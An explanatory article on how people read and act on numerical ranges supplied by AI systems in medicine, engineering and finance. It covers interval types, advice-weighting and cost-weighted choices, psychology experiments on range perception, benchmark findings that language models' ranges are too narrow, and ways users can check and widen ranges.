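# How people act on AI-supplied numerical ranges in engineering, medicine and finance

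## What a numerical range states and how it becomes a decision

A numerical range is a lower and an upper number for a quantity that nobody knows exactly. AI systems and other predictive models increasingly supply such ranges to people who must choose a single number. A dosing program suggests 40 to 60 mg of a drug, and a doctor prescribes one dose. A structural model puts the peak wind pressure on a wall panel at 0.8 to 1.4 kilopascals, and an engineer decides what load the panel must withstand. A valuation model estimates an 80% chance that a house will sell for between $380,000 and $420,000, and the owner sets an asking price. Each system could instead have given a point estimate, a single best guess such as 50 mg. A range also indicates how far off that guess may be, but only to a reader who knows what kind of range it is.

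### Five meanings of "40 to 60"

The same two numbers can mean quite different things. In the table below, "40 to 60" refers to milligrams of a drug, except in the row on reference ranges, where it is a blood test result.

| Kind of range or statement | What "40 to 60" means |
|---|---|
| Prediction interval (80%) | The dose that this one patient turns out to need has an 80% chance of lying between 40 and 60. |
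| Confidence interval (80%) | The average need of all such patients is probably between 40 and 60; the method behind the range captures the true average in 80% of repeated samples. |
| Recommended range | Prescribe something between 40 and 60. |
| Reference range | Most healthy people of a given group test between 40 and 60. |
| Confidence statement | "I am 80% sure it is between 40 and 60": a probability or phrase that the system attaches to its answer. |

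Prediction and confidence intervals are easy to confuse because the same data yield both. Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021), in *Coverage Intervals*, worked out each from sixteen measurements of the iron content of an ore powder, a reference material from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The measurements averaged 67.10%, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.47. The 95% confidence interval for the average of the whole material ran from 66.85% to 67.35%. The 95% prediction interval for one unit, the one a customer actually receives, ran from 66.07% to 68.14%, about four times as wide. With n measurements of mean m and standard deviation s, and a multiplier t that depends on the stated level (2.131 here), the formulas are:

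confidence interval = m ± t × s/√n

prediction interval = m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

More measurements shrink the confidence interval toward zero because the average is known more precisely, but they cannot shrink the prediction interval below the spread among units. Five of the sixteen measurements lie below 66.85%, so a customer who took that figure as the minimum for a single unit would often be wrong. Luko and Brown (2024), writing for the standards body ASTM International, state that when intervals assume a distribution, the prediction interval is always wider than the confidence interval at the same level and sample size. Engineers also encounter the tolerance interval, which is meant to contain a set proportion of all units. For the ore powder, the interval meant to contain 90% of units, with 95% confidence, was 65.95% to 68.25%.

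A decision about one patient, one panel or one house therefore calls for a prediction interval. Commercial labels are little help in identifying one. Opendoor, a company that buys and sells homes, uses "confidence interval" for the value ranges on property websites, giving the example of a $410,000 estimate with a range of $380,000 to $450,000, but a seller with one house needs a range for one price, not an average. Zillow's *5 Helpful Tips for Talking With Clients About the Zestimate*, a page for estate agents about the site's automated valuation, describes the range as showing "the high and low estimated values of a home", without giving a probability.

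A recommended range is an instruction, and it carries no probability unless the system states one. US drug labels are deliberately written this way. The Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Dosage and Administration Section of Labeling* (2023) asks manufacturers to write dosing sections in "command language" and generally to leave out efficacy figures, such as the share of patients who responded. A doctor who reads "40 to 60 mg" on a label learns what to give, but not how likely 40 mg is to be enough. The guidance also distinguishes a dose, the amount a patient takes at one time, from a dosage, which includes how often the patient takes it. A chatbot that gives "40 to 60 mg" without a frequency has therefore given only a dose.

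Laboratories usually set a reference range to cover the middle 95% of results from a healthy group, so one healthy person in twenty falls outside it. With ten independent tests, only about 60% of healthy people fall inside the range on all ten (0.95^10). Timbrell (2024) explains in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* that the older name, "normal range", misleads because patients may take "normal" to mean "healthy" and see a result outside the range as bad news. The choice of group also matters. Black people tend to have higher vitamin B12 levels than other groups, but most B12 ranges come from white populations, and Timbrell thinks it likely that doctors have missed deficiencies as a result. The edge of the range also doesn't separate the healthy from the ill. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* points out that laboratories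 need decision limits for that, which they derive from data on patients.

A confidence statement can accompany a range or a point estimate. If it accompanies only a point estimate, as in "50 mg, fairly certain", the reader can't tell whether the alternative to 50 mg is 52 mg or 90 mg.

### Coverage and width

The stated level of a range is the probability, such as 80%, that the true value lies within it, and it should be given with the two endpoints. If a range of 40 to 60 is equally likely to miss on either side, the true value has a one in four chance of exceeding 60 when the stated level is 50%, and a one in forty chance when it is 95%.

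Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. A system is calibrated when its coverage equals the stated level, and its ranges are too narrow when coverage falls short. Both terms describe many ranges taken together. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) stresses this point about conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to set the size of a range so that coverage reaches the stated level. The guarantee holds on average over cases, and no method can extend it to each individual case without further assumptions about the data. Suppose a dosing system's 80% ranges contain the right dose for 85% of patients with healthy kidneys and for 35% of patients with failing ones. If one patient in ten has failing kidneys, overall coverage is exactly 80% and the system is calibrated, but a kidney specialist would be right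 to distrust its ranges for patients with failing kidneys.

A calibrated range can also be too wide to be useful. Suppose the middle 80% of homes in a city sell for between $200,000 and $900,000. A program that printed this range for every house would be perfectly calibrated at 80% and useless to anyone setting a price. A second program prints its estimate plus or minus $20,000, also labeled 80%, but only half of all sales fall inside. Its ranges are too narrow, as AI-supplied ranges often are, but they provide much more information about each house. If its errors follow a normal distribution, a seller aware of its record could widen the range to about $38,000 either side and have a calibrated range about a ninth as wide as the first program's. A seller who has to take the range at face value can't make this correction, and can't tell from the two numbers that the 80% label is false.

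### How far people move toward advice

Someone who receives a range often has a number in mind already. Researchers measure the pull of advice on that number with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an engineer first guesses 40, sees advice of 50 and settles on 46. The engineer moved 6 of the 10 units toward the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The calculation needs the first guess because the person may have started close to the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer close to the advice therefore proves little by itself.

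*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The usual benchmark is 0.5, because the average of two independent, equally good estimates beats either one. When one estimate is better, it should get more weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the weight as w = r/(1 + r), where r is how precise the person thinks the advice is relative to the initial estimate. The engineer's weight of 0.6 fits someone who thinks the advice is one and a half times as precise as the initial estimate.

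Statisticians define precision as one over the square of the typical error, so an adviser whose errors are half the size of one's own is four times as precise and should get a weight of 0.8, provided the two sets of errors are independent and neither tends high or low. An AI range half as wide as one's own would justify that weight if it were calibrated. If the AI's true errors are as large as one's own, the proper weight is still 0.5, and anyone who relies on the width of the range will give the AI too much weight.

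The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first guess. For example, a move from 49 to 51 after advice of 50 gives a weight of 2. Researchers commonly record a move away from the advice as zero, which biases the average toward finding that people take advice, as Bailey and colleagues note. Averages can also hide what people do. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean of 0.3 may come from a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. The formula also needs the advice to be a single number. If the advice is a range of 45 to 55, a move from 40 to 45 scores 0.5 against the midpoint and 1 against the nearer end.

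Whether it is good to give advice a high weight depends on whether the advice is right. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found three competing ways of measuring reliance. Ten studies compared only the final answer with the advice, so someone who was already wrong before receiving wrong advice, and stayed wrong, counted as over-reliant. Another ten counted only cases where just one of the two, the person's first answer or the AI's, was right. They measured how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who began right kept their answer despite wrong advice. The remaining two tried to measure the influence of the technology itself, whether helpful or harmful.

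Most of this work concerns tasks with a right and a wrong answer, and 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Numerical advice is rarely simply right or wrong. Reliance on it can instead be judged by whether moving toward the advice brought the person nearer the true value, but this measure still misses cases where someone rightly trusts a sound range and then picks the wrong number from it.

### Choosing one number

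Acting on 50, the midpoint of a range of 40 to 60, makes sense if the true value is equally likely to be above or below it and if errors in either direction do equal harm. Often neither is true. Prices and loads tend to have a longer tail on the high side. If an 80% range of 20 to 80 comes from a lognormal distribution, a standard model for such quantities, the true value is equally likely to be above or below 40, and the midpoint of 50 is too high two times in three. Unequal harm is even more common. For example, a beam that is too strong wastes some steel, but one that is too weak may fail.

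A rule from inventory planning handles unequal costs. Its textbook case is a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing the day's demand. Let Cu be the cost per unit of choosing too low a number and Co the cost per unit of choosing too high. The best number to act on is the one that the true value has probability q of falling below, where

q = Cu / (Cu + Co)

This number is the cost-weighted quantile. Raising the chosen number by one unit saves Cu if the true value is higher still and wastes Co if it is not. Each increase therefore lowers the expected cost as long as Cu × (chance the true value is higher) exceeds Co × (chance it is lower), and the two sides are equal at q.

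Suppose an 80% range of 40 to 60 comes from a normal distribution, with a 10% chance of a miss on each side, and each unit too low costs nine times as much as each unit too high. Then q = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so the best number to act on is the 90th percentile, which is 60, the upper end of the range. With equal costs it would be 50, with costs of 3 to 1 about 55, and with costs of 19 to 1 about 63, which is outside the range. If each unit too high costs $1 and each unit too low costs $9, acting on 50 costs an average of $31 per decision, and acting on 60 costs about $14.

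If the true spread is twice what the range implies, the 40-to-60 range covers the true value about 48% of the time instead of 80%. The true value exceeds 60 about 26% of the time instead of 10%, so someone who wanted to keep that chance at 10% should have acted on about 70. A range that is too narrow harms people for whom an overestimate and an underestimate are not equally bad, including most of those who set doses and loads. When the two are equally bad, the best choice is 50 under either spread.

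The calculation needs the shape of the distribution, which two numbers do not supply. Hullman and colleagues raise a similar problem with sets of possible diagnoses, which do not show which members are more likely. They describe some decision makers who treat every member of the set as equally likely and rule out everything else, and others who guard against the worst case within the set. Applied to a range of 40 to 60 with costs of 9 to 1, both approaches give 58. Neither can give a number outside the range, however lopsided the costs.

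The rule also assumes that each further unit of error does as much harm as the last. Toxicity and structural failure often set in at a threshold, so in those cases it is natural to ask what number the true value has only a 1% chance of exceeding. For the stated range, that number is 68. If the true spread is twice as large, the true value has about a 12% chance of exceeding 68, and the number it has a 1% chance of exceeding is 86.

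## How people read a range

To find a cost-weighted quantile, a reader needs the stated level of a range and the shape of the distribution behind it, but few ranges come with both. People therefore make their own assumptions about what the width and the two ends mean and how likely the values in between are. Psychologists have tested these assumptions mainly on students and paid online participants, using ranges from human experts such as geologists, climate scientists and market analysts. None of the experiments described below used an AI as the source, so their results apply to AI-supplied ranges only by analogy.

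### A narrow range as a sign of knowledge

Even when people know the right answer, many prefer a narrow range that misses it to a wide one that contains it. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked people to rank estimates by preference. For the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, the estimates were 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and participants were given the correct answer, 159. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports that 90% thought the narrow estimate better. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) reports that 90% also preferred "730 to 780" to "700 to 1,500" as an estimate of the air distance from Chicago to New York, which is 713 miles.

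Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure accuracy relative to the precision that the speaker claimed. An example in their earlier *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990) is a man who promises to arrive at 5:00 and another who promises to come at "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15, but the first seems later. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give the formula as

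L = |t − m| / g + α × ln(g)

where t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range, g its width, and α the weight that people put on informativeness, which Yaniv and Foster estimated at 0.74. A lower L is better. The narrow UN estimate scores 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.1, and the wide one scores 0.1 + 4.1, or about 4.1 before rounding. Precision alone doesn't win, though: an estimate of 130 to 132 would score 14.5.

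When the midpoint is wrong, the formula gives the best score to a range too narrow to contain the true value. The best width is 1/α, or 1.35, times the midpoint's error, but the range must be at least twice as wide as the error to contain the true value. A forecaster with normally distributed errors who wanted the best average score would choose ranges that contain the true value about 41% of the time. In 1997, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 students for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions, and the ranges contained the answer 43% of the time. The match may be a coincidence, since α came from a different study, but a preference for informative ranges could by itself produce ranges this narrow.

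Units can have a similar effect to width. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers consider an estimate more precise, and have more confidence in it, when it is in finer units. If a program prints "365 days" instead of "1 year" only because of a formatting choice, readers may therefore have more confidence in the estimate than it warrants.

### A wide range as a sign of ignorance

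The same habit makes wide ranges seem less certain. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, showed 923 people, mostly American online workers and British students, forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists. In one version, the first team predicted warming of 1.1 to 6.4 °C and the second 2.2 to 5.4 °C. Most people chose the wide range when asked which conveyed more uncertainty, and the narrow range when asked which conveyed more certainty.

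When people were asked which range was more likely, or more certain, to be correct, their answers changed but did not fully reverse. Only about 40% chose the wide range, about 25% still chose the narrow one, and most of the others called the two equal. The narrow range can't be more likely to be correct, because every outcome inside it also lies inside the wide one. In a further experiment, 105 students in Oslo read an explanation of two ways of thinking, one linking width with uncertainty and the other linking it with being correct, and rated each on seven-point scales. They found the first more natural, but by an average of only 0.42 points.

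People seem to interpret a range much better when it comes with a probability. In the first experiment by Teigen and colleagues, 250 Americans compared two geologists who predicted how far lava would flow. One said 25 to 35 km and the other said 5 to 55 km, without probabilities, and 88% of participants thought the first geologist was more certain. The second experiment concerned a flood, and gave the narrow range a probability of 50% and the wide one 90%. There, 87% thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain. The scenarios differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating probabilities, but the reversal is large. If a website or chatbot gives a range without a probability, users can judge certainty only by the range's width.

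What people infer from a range's width also depends on the quantity. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, contrasts the price of a flight with the distance flown. Ticket prices vary, so someone who gives a wide range may know the market well, but the distance is fixed, so a wide range suggests ignorance. Many AI-supplied ranges reflect both variation and ignorance. A range for a house's sale price reflects differences among buyers as well as information the model lacks about the house, and the endpoints don't show how much comes from each. Some readers instead attribute a range to the experts' self-interest or incompetence. These were among the most common explanations in the research on health risks that *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization, and risk protection* reviews.

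### When a miss is costly

Yaniv and Foster think the preference for narrow ranges is reasonable. People usually exchange estimates in conversation, and the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker to be informative as well as truthful. A forecast of 2% to 20% inflation is very likely to be right, but it is too wide to help anyone choose a mortgage. For 95% of their ranges to contain the true answer, half of the students who gave 95% ranges would have had to make them at least 17 times as wide. Widened 17 times, a guess of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States would become anything up to 740 million.

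Individual students gave wider ranges where their errors were larger, with an average correlation of 0.76 between width and error (both on a logarithmic scale). The typical error was about as large as the width of the range. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading an intuitive range as a hint about how large an error to expect. Readers are often right to trust a narrow range more than a wide one from the same person, as long as they don't assume that the true value must lie inside it.

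This defense is weaker when a reader has to act on one end of the range. Suppose two models estimate the peak wind pressure on a wall panel, with the UN figures divided by 100. One gives 1.40 to 1.50 kilopascals, the other gives 0.5 to 3.0, and the actual peak is 1.59. The first range still scores better on Yaniv and Foster's formula. But an engineer who designs for the upper end, with no safety factor, would be 0.09 kilopascals short with the first range and have 1.41 to spare with the second. If costs rise in proportion to the error, the wide range is the better basis for the design when each unit of shortfall costs more than about 16 times as much as each unit of excess. If the panel fails as soon as the pressure exceeds its strength, it would fail when designed to the narrow range and survive when designed to the wide one.

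The defense also assumes that the speaker chooses the width of a range with a listener in mind. The width of a statistical model's range comes from the model's formula and data, and the range may be narrow only because the model leaves out a source of error. The correlation that Yaniv and Foster found among students may not hold for such ranges.

The closest thing to an experimental test with money at stake comes from Isengildina and Mattos, who asked 39 economics students to imagine that they owned ten shares and could buy price forecasts to help decide when to sell. The students compared forecasts of various widths, each paired with a final share price, with a reference forecast that was $4 wide and cost $30. In the statistical model that fitted best, they would pay about $4.10 more for a forecast that contained the final price, but $2.46 less for each extra dollar of width. Leaving aside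 a smaller effect of relative error, an extra $1.67 of width cancelled the premium for containing the final price. People in this situation seem to value coverage, but only if the range is narrow enough. However, the shares were imaginary, and no student lost anything when a forecast missed.

### The ends as walls

Once people know the outcome, they tend to judge a range by whether the outcome fell inside it. The clearest example is the flood experiment by Teigen and colleagues, in which one geologist gave a 50% chance that the water would extend 4 to 7 km and another gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. A single normal distribution centered on 5.5 km fits both ranges almost exactly, so the two geologists could have held the same view of the flood. The 248 participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, always outside the narrow range and inside or at the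 edge of the wide one. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), they gave the wide range an average of 6.06 and the narrow one 3.17, even though the outcome should fall outside a sound 50% range half the time.

When the outcome fell inside the range, its distance from the center hardly affected how people judged the forecast. In the fourth experiment, 180 Norwegian students read that one hydrologist expected a lake to rise by 40 cm and another by 20 to 60 cm. The students rated the range about equally correct whether the lake rose by 40, 50 or 60 cm, and much less correct at 70 cm. Their trust in the second hydrologist followed the same pattern. They rated the point estimate less correct the further the rise was from 40 cm. Distance also matters when the outcome falls outside a range. In the flood experiment, people judged a narrow range less harshly when the water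 stopped 1 km beyond its end than when it stopped 2 km beyond.

In the third experiment, people judged a forecast more by whether its range contained the outcome than by how close its best guess was. One forecast put a flood at 2 to 8 km, most likely 5, and another at 5 to 7 km, most likely 6. The water reached 8 km, so the second forecast had the closer best guess, but people rated the first as more correct. Adding confidence levels of 90% and 70% made no clear difference to these ratings. More numerate students rated the two forecasts even further apart. Stating confidence levels thus appears to change how certain a forecaster seems, but not how people judge a miss.

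These results seem to conflict with Yaniv and Foster's finding that 90% preferred a narrow range that just missed. Teigen and colleagues point out that their own study asked how correct each estimate was, while Yaniv and Foster asked which one people preferred. In Yaniv and Foster's questions, the narrow range also missed only slightly, and the wide range was so wide that it was misleading. Both findings may well hold. If so, people who supply ranges face conflicting incentives, because a narrow range looks expert when it is given but a wide one looks accurate once the outcome is known. Yaniv and Foster note that the reward for being informative comes immediately, while the reward for accuracy has to wait for the outcome.

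Wording can make people treat the end of a range less strictly. In the fifth experiment, 195 students completed forecasts based on a prediction that a lake would rise by 20 to 60 cm. Most chose 60 cm as the amount by which the lake "can" rise, and those students still rated that forecast as fairly correct when the lake rose by 70 cm.

### The values in between

Most ranges don't indicate which values inside them are more likely. In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) report three studies of what people assume. Participants chose among three options: all values equally likely, the middle more likely, or the ends more likely. According to the summary in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019), people who had no other clues split fairly evenly between the first two, and a few chose the third. Giving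 a best estimate along with the range led more people to favor the middle.

Other experiments have found different mixtures. *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* reports that people's probability estimates came close to a normal distribution. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) told 200 students that a town's yearly rainfall had a 95% chance of being within 12 inches of its 30-inch average, then asked for the chance that it would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches. If rainfall follows a normal distribution, the answers are about 38%, 68% and 86%. If it is spread evenly over the range, the first answer drops to 24%. The students also saw ranges with stated levels of 90%, 75% and 60%, all drawn from nearly the same distribution. They inferred a distribution that was too spread out or nearly flat more often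 from the 95% ranges than from the 75% ranges.

The two studies differ on numeracy. Dieckmann and colleagues found that people who are good with numbers are more likely to see the middle of a range as most probable. Rinne and Mazzocco found that such people are more accurate overall but also more prone to treat all values in the range as equally likely. The tasks may explain the difference, since one study asked people to choose a shape from three options and the other asked them to estimate three probabilities in under twenty seconds.

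Treating all values inside a range as equally likely is a larger error for a 95% range than for an 80% range. A reader who does this, and also rules out values outside the range, expects the middle half to contain the true value 50% of the time. For a normal distribution, the correct figure is 48% with an 80% range and 67% with a 95% range. With an 80% range, the worse error is ruling out values beyond the ends, because one outcome in five falls there.

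Some readers instead settle on one end of the range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Johnson and Slovic in which a message gave the most likely cancer risk from a chemical in drinking water as 1 in a million, with a possible range from zero to 10 in a million. About half of the participants took the highest number to be the correct one. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found that people's worldviews and wishes also affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought likely, even after allowing for numeracy. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct reading clear. A seller who hopes for $420,000 may therefore think values near that end of a valuation range are more likely than a buyer does.

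### Confidence intervals and trained readers

Training in research does not reliably prevent people from misreading a range. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) gave 120 researchers and 442 first-year students a fictional 95% confidence interval for a mean, running from 0.1 to 0.4, and six statements about it. All six were false by the usual textbook definition. One said that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, but by that definition the 95% is how often the method produces an interval containing the true mean over repeated samples, not the probability that a particular interval contains it. On average, the researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements, and the students, who had not yet taken a statistics course, accepted 3.51.

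García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) argued that some of the six statements in the questionnaire are acceptable on another established interpretation of confidence intervals. The questionnaire also contained no correct statements and no option to skip a statement, so guesses registered as misconceptions. They repeated the study with two correct statements added and let master's students mark the answers they would rather have left blank. With those answers removed, the master's students favored the correct statements, while first-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements equally often. The original result therefore probably overstates how many trained people hold a definite false belief, though many may still be confused.

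The disputed statement is often harmless for someone choosing a dose or a price. When there is little other information about an average, treating the interval as 95% likely to contain it gives a reasonable answer. Mistaking a confidence interval for a prediction interval is far more harmful, but the questionnaire did not test for that mistake. In the ore powder example above, the 95% confidence interval for the average would contain the iron content of the next single unit only about 40% of the time.

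## Checking whether the range is wide enough

Reading a range correctly doesn't help if its stated confidence level is wrong. Checking that level requires comparing past ranges with what happened. Researchers have done this for many language models, using questions with known answers, and the ranges were nearly always too narrow.

### What tests of language models have found

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model on FermiEval, a benchmark of questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (10^13 for the pennies). On 500 test questions, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at a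 stated level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

The researchers hypothesize that the models' ranges leave out the tails. A model may have a sensible distribution for the answer, but each reply draws on only part of it, as if that part were the whole. If the part holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range covers 0.9 × 65%, or 59%, and a 99% range covers 64%, close to the coverage of GPT-4o-mini's ranges. But a model that gave the same range at every requested level would produce similar figures. Somewhat better evidence comes from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible answer. Ranges built from these covered 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels, so the model's internal distribution was wider than its stated ranges.

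These models are now old, and *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 larger ones. It asked them for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from news stories, such as the size of the 2025 shortfall in silver supply. The models could search earlier articles before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the 90% target, with coverage of 79.1%. GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. About a quarter of the questions concerned business, finance and technology, but the paper doesn't report their coverage separately. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, where house prices in dollars lie.

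The results in medicine are no better. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, gave three language models the protocols of 655 clinical trials and asked for 90% ranges for the difference in outcome rates between two groups of patients. Claude Sonnet 5's ranges contained the observed difference in 70% of the 878 comparisons, and those of two smaller models did so in 58% and 59%. Sonnet 5's training data may have included some of the trial results, which would inflate its coverage.

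*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found far lower coverage for questions about whole populations, such as a country's diabetes rate or the typical salary for a job. On 400 questions, the 95% ranges of 11 models covered between 9% and 44% of the true values, depending on the model. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% ranges covered 42.6% of the population figures in this test, while its 90% ranges covered up to 72.6% of the news outcomes in QuantSightBench.

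Newer models also produce ranges that are too narrow when they have data to analyze. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, artificial datasets with known answers and the software to analyze them. The models' 95% ranges for the effect of one variable on another contained the true value only 39% of the time. The figure was 79% on clean data and 29% where the measurements were noisiest. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the range was too narrow, and the typical range of this kind needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true value. Nearly all the failed analyses examined used standard statistical methods to compute the range, as did the successful ones, so a range isn't trustworthy merely because statistical code produced it.

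Good calibration on single answers doesn't guarantee good calibration on ranges. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares models' stated confidence in an answer with how often they are right, and Claude Opus 4.6 was off by about 7 percentage points on average. In QuantSightBench, the same model's 90% ranges contained the correct value 16 points less often than they should have. The two benchmarks use different questions, but someone who has found a model's "90% sure" reliable shouldn't assume the same of its 90% ranges.

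Models built for one task can do much better. *Uncertainty Quantification-Incorporated Ensemble Model for Personalized Prediction of Severe Radiotherapy-Induced Immunosuppression* (2026) describes a model that predicts how low a cancer patient's count of certain white blood cells will fall during treatment. After its developers tuned the ranges on a separate set of patients, the 90% ranges contained the actual value in 92.76% of test cases.

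### Counting hits

Coverage varies so much with the question that a published figure is a poor guide to how a system will do on one hospital's patients or one city's houses, so users need their own records. For each case, they should write down both ends of the range and its stated level before the outcome is known, and add the outcome later. They should include cases where nobody acted on the range, because leaving them out can bias the count.

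The next step is to count the hits and ask how easily a calibrated system could have done as badly. For 90% ranges and independent cases, the chance of m or more misses in n cases is

P = sum, for j from m to n, of C(n, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. A calibrated system would get 22 or fewer hits in 30 only about 0.8% of the time, so bad luck is a poor explanation for such a record. It would get 8 or fewer in 10 about 26% of the time. By the standard exact method, 8 hits in 10 is compatible with true coverage anywhere from 44% to 97%, which shows almost nothing. With 22 in 30, the span is 54% to 88%.

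The table shows how many misses it takes to reject a stated level of 90% at the conventional 5% threshold. The last column gives the chance of seeing that many misses if true coverage is 75%, which is GPT-5.4's approximate coverage in QuantSightBench.

| Cases | Misses needed | Chance if coverage is 90% | Chance if coverage is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 22% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 59% |
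| 30 | 7 | 2.6% | 65% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 84% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 99% |

A check on ten cases would therefore pass such a system more than three times in four. Even a perfect record leaves the true error rate uncertain. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026), a statistics paper on the structure of data, gives the 95% upper limit on that rate after n cases without an error as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 4.9% for 60 cases. By the same formula, a system with a stated level of 99% would need 299 hits in a row to rule out a miss rate above 1%.

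These calculations assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Thirty houses sold during the same sudden fall in prices may all miss for the same reason, so they are much weaker evidence than thirty sales spread over several years. Counting misses above and below the range separately also helps. An engineer who designs to the upper end of a 90% range expects the true value to exceed it one time in twenty. If all eight misses in 30 were above the range, the chance of so many at that rate would be below 0.01%.

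A long record can hide a recent decline in coverage. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) calculates coverage over a moving window of 100 cases, which can reveal persistent misses after conditions change. Repeating the test every month is likely to produce more false alarms than the table implies.

### Scoring width and misses together

Counting how often ranges contain the true value doesn't show whether they are narrow enough to use. In *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning* (2026), a model's 90% ranges for students' scores on a 100-point mental health scale contained the actual score in 84.3% of 89 cases. That shortfall could be due to chance (p about 0.07), but the ranges were 35 points wide. The paper concludes that the model is of no use for decisions about individuals, whatever its coverage.

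The Winkler score, which both FermiEval and QuantSightBench use, penalizes width and misses together:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance of the true value outside the range

L and U are the ends of the range, and α is 1 minus the stated level. Lower scores are better. Suppose an 80% range for a house runs from $380,000 to $420,000. If the house sells for $410,000, the score is the width, 40,000. If it sells for $430,000, the score is 40,000 + 10 × 10,000 = 140,000.

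The multiplier 2/α makes an honest range the best one to report, by the same reasoning as for the cost-weighted quantile. Each extra dollar of width adds 1 to the penalty and each dollar of a miss adds 2/α, so the best upper end leaves a chance of α/2 above it, as in a calibrated range with equal tails. Yaniv and Foster's formula does not make the honest range the best one to report.

The score can settle the earlier comparison between two house-price programs whose ranges are both labeled 80%. The program that prints $200,000 to $900,000 for every house scores at least 700,000. The other prints its estimate plus or minus $20,000, and its ranges contain the sale price half the time. If its errors are normally distributed, its score averages about 128,000. Widening its ranges to plus or minus $38,000 lowers the average to about 104,000.

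When quantities differ greatly in size, the largest dominate the average score. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the two ends of the range and the true value before calculating the Winkler score. GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.4 on this measure, although its ranges contained the true value slightly less often (74.6% of the time against 75.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges, but they contained the true value only 68% of the time. A Winkler score has no natural pass mark, so it is mainly useful for comparing systems, or versions of one system, on the same cases.

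### Widening the ranges

A user who finds that ranges are too narrow can widen them, and past cases show by how much. This is more direct than telling people that a system is poorly calibrated and leaving them to make the correction. Suppose a valuation program gives 90% ranges and the user has 19 past sales. The conformal adjustment then has four steps:

1. Score each sale by how far the price fell outside its range. If the price was inside, the score is minus the distance to the nearer end. For a range of $380,000 to $420,000, a price of $434,000 scores 14,000 and a price of $405,000 scores −15,000.
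2. Sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the stated level and round up: 20 × 0.9 = 18.
4. Take the 18th score and move both ends of every new range outward by that amount.

Suppose 14 of the 19 prices fell inside their ranges and the other five have positive scores of 3,000, 6,000, 9,000, 14,000 and 31,000. The 18th-lowest score is 14,000, so a new range of $380,000 to $420,000 becomes $366,000 to $434,000. If the 18th-lowest score had been negative, the ranges would have been too wide and the same rule would have narrowed them.

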